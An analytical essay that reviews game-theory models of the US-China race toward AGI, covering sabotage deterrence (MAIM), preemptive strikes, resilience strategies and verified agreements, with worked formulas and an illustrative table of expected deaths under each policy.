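Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A modeler assigns each player a payoff for every combination of choices, then works out what each would do. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of such games to study the United States and China. Both players are governments, so deaths affect the result only to the extent that they lower a government's payoff.

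1. **A single choice.** The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. Suppose both economies grow by 4 percent if neither government sabotages the other and by 2 percent if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 5 percent and its victim 1 percent. Sabotage pays either way, so both end up with 2 percent. Root finds the same pattern: cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each government chooses sabotage. The public shares in that loss through lower incomes. Economic growth is a poor measure of the danger to people's lives, since an attack can kill many people without doing much to a country's growth.

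2. **"Wonder weapons."** Root then adds the chance that AGI leads to destabilizing new weapons. Winning becomes more valuable and losing more frightening, which makes competition worse. The loss is the state's security in the first place. For the public, it depends on whether anyone uses the weapons.

3. **Repeated play.** Players who meet again and again can often cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Root finds that repetition makes this rivalry worse.

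4. **Preemptive strikes.** Allowing each side to attack first adds still more instability. The people in and around the targets would be the first to suffer, but a model with two players can register their deaths only as a cost to their government.

5. **Shared catastrophe.** The last game adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that escapes control and the spread of dangerous systems. Here Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear.

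Governments in these games compete hardest when the payoffs reflect their power over each other, and they can cooperate when the payoffs include a disaster that would hit both. If this is right, a government that gave full weight to its people's lives would be less inclined toward sabotage than one concerned mainly with its rank. But the games cannot show how large the shared danger is, because the modeler chooses the payoffs.

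An earlier RAND model makes the tipping point exact. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration costs both countries c, which stands for misuse, lost control and conflict between great powers. A country gains by accelerating alone when

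(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12 points, before the cost. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 60 points, though each could have expected 70 if both had been careful. If c is 15, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, so the countries need some way to assure each other that they will hold back.

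The model represents the public's risk through the cost c, which a government may set too low. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population and Chinese people about 17 percent. If a catastrophe killed people everywhere in equal proportion, a government that counted only its own citizens' deaths would ignore at least four-fifths of all deaths. In the example, each government could put the cost at 10 and race, even if the true cost to the world were far above 12. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of the risk and include no third countries, so their model cannot capture this.

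The model does not include sabotage, but it shows how a threat of sabotage could work. If rivals were likely to damage any accelerated project, accelerating would give a smaller lead. Suppose x rose from 0.3 to 0.4. The gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.1 × 60, or 6 points, and holding back would become stable even with c at 10. This is the best formal argument for MAIM, but it leaves out the risk that sabotage might start a war, which an assessor would have to subtract from the benefit.

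Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until somebody builds AGI. If p is the chance that nobody builds it in a given round, C is what a careful country earns in that round while the other is careful too, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone, both can stay careful when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

With the first set of numbers, the second bracket equals 2. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, careful development needs to yield only about 0.2 points more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to yield 2 points more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, unless governments come to see the shared loss as larger than the gain, and this is a reason to negotiate early.

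The end of the race also explains why nuclear deterrence is a poor model for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. A first strike pays only if the attacker's gain from success is larger than

(cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If striking costs 1, retaliation costs 100 and the strike works half the time, a successful strike must gain more than 102 to make striking worthwhile. If secure second-strike forces cut the chance of success to one in ten, the gain must exceed 910. In the AGI race, the paper assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field, leaving nobody able to retaliate. Holding back also offers little safety, because the follower suffers as much as the leader if the leader's AI escapes control. MAIM is meant to supply the missing penalty through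 attacks made before anyone has won. If the winner's lead would be smaller than the paper assumes, as Mazarr and others expect, MAIM is less necessary.

Other researchers doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing is self-defeating. A race is attractive to governments that believe superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. But if they are right, a rival has a strong reason to go to war to prevent it, and an AI that escaped control would have the same power. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too.

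Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They think deterrence could prevent a race but risks military and even nuclear escalation, so they prefer cooperation and are open only to carefully designed threats.

If these researchers are right, governments need reassurance more than threats. But a trust dilemma exists only if both governments believe in the shared danger. If they think the danger is small, they are back in the prisoner's dilemma and will race. The public is then in more danger than either government believes, and a threat of sabotage would help the public most. But governments may also be least likely to make the threat then, because a government that sees little danger in superintelligence has little reason to risk a war to stop it.

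### Alternatives on the same sum

An assessor also has to compare MAIM with other ways of making the race less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against AI-enabled forces, which should reduce the chance of war. It is not meant to win the race or slow it. Projects would continue at the same speed, so the strategy would do little to prevent a loss of control over AI.

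Mazarr goes further, proposing mutual restraint and resilience. He accepts that promises not to attack would not be enough between countries that trust each other so little, and suggests that they also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The plan's preparations for attacks and accidents could reduce deaths from AI misuse or accidents. But both countries would keep pace with each other in AI, so much of the risk of losing control of it would remain.

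Resilience might also reduce the motive to race. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as fires are. A country that handles them well could end up ahead of one that built AGI first but suffered more from it. If governments believed this, coming second would frighten them less. Jackson doesn't discuss who within a country would be harmed, but anyone assessing individual risk has to, because a nation could come out ahead while the accidents fell mostly on people with little protection.

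Verified agreements to limit AI development are the most ambitious alternative, because they could reduce all three dangers. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The two governments are at least discussing AI, which was among the topics of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But an agreement would need inspections that both sides trusted, and it would protect people only while it lasted.

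The table uses invented numbers to compare the options. It splits the 5 percent chance of catastrophe into 3 percent for lost control and 2 percent for misuse, and adds a 3 percent chance of a war that kills 5 percent of people. Misuse kills 10 percent of people, except under restraint and resilience, where better preparation lowers that to 6 percent. The last two columns give the average deaths per 100,000 people over a decade. The first is for a loss of control that kills 10 percent of people (9 percent with better preparation), and the second is for one that kills everyone.

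| Policy | Chance of lost control | Chance of misuse | Chance of war | Deaths if lost control kills about 10% | Deaths if lost control kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 3% | 2% | 3% | 650 | 3,350 |
| Sabotage threat that calms the rivalry | 2% | 2% | 2% | 500 | 2,300 |
| Sabotage threat that inflames it | 2% | 2% | 6% | 700 | 2,500 |
| Rideout | 3% | 2% | 1.5% | 575 | 3,275 |
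| Restraint and resilience | 3% | 2% | 2% | 490 | 3,220 |
| Verified agreement that holds | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 350 | 1,250 |

If lost control would kill a tenth of humanity, restraint and resilience protects the public about as well as a sabotage threat that works as its supporters hope, and much better than one that worsens the rivalry. If lost control would kill everyone, even a threat that worsens the rivalry protects the public better than both resilience plans, because preparation would not help anyone survive. The choice between Mazarr's and Hendrycks's proposals therefore depends less on how governments behave in a crisis than on how deadly an escaped AI would be.

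The agreement is the best option in both columns, but only if it holds. If a failed agreement leads back to the unrestrained race, the agreement needs a better than 53 percent chance of holding to beat restraint and resilience in the first column, but only about a 6 percent chance in the second.

Another possibility is to get through the dangerous period faster. In RAND's 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve stability, because the greatest danger is the long, ambiguous period before anyone has it. Haste could reduce the total chance of war even if it made each year more dangerous. For example, a 1 percent yearly chance of war over ten years comes to about 10 percent, while a 2 percent yearly chance over four years comes to about 8 percent. But haste would also leave less time for safety work, so anyone who thinks losing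 control of AI is the main danger would expect it to cause more deaths.

Governments could also combine these options. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce an agreement. Suppose an agreement has a 50 percent chance of holding without the threat and a 70 percent chance with it, and that the threat raises the chance of war by one percentage point. If losing control of AI kills a tenth of people, the threat reduces the average death toll only from 500 to 490 per 100,000. If it kills everyone, the toll falls from 2,300 to 1,930.
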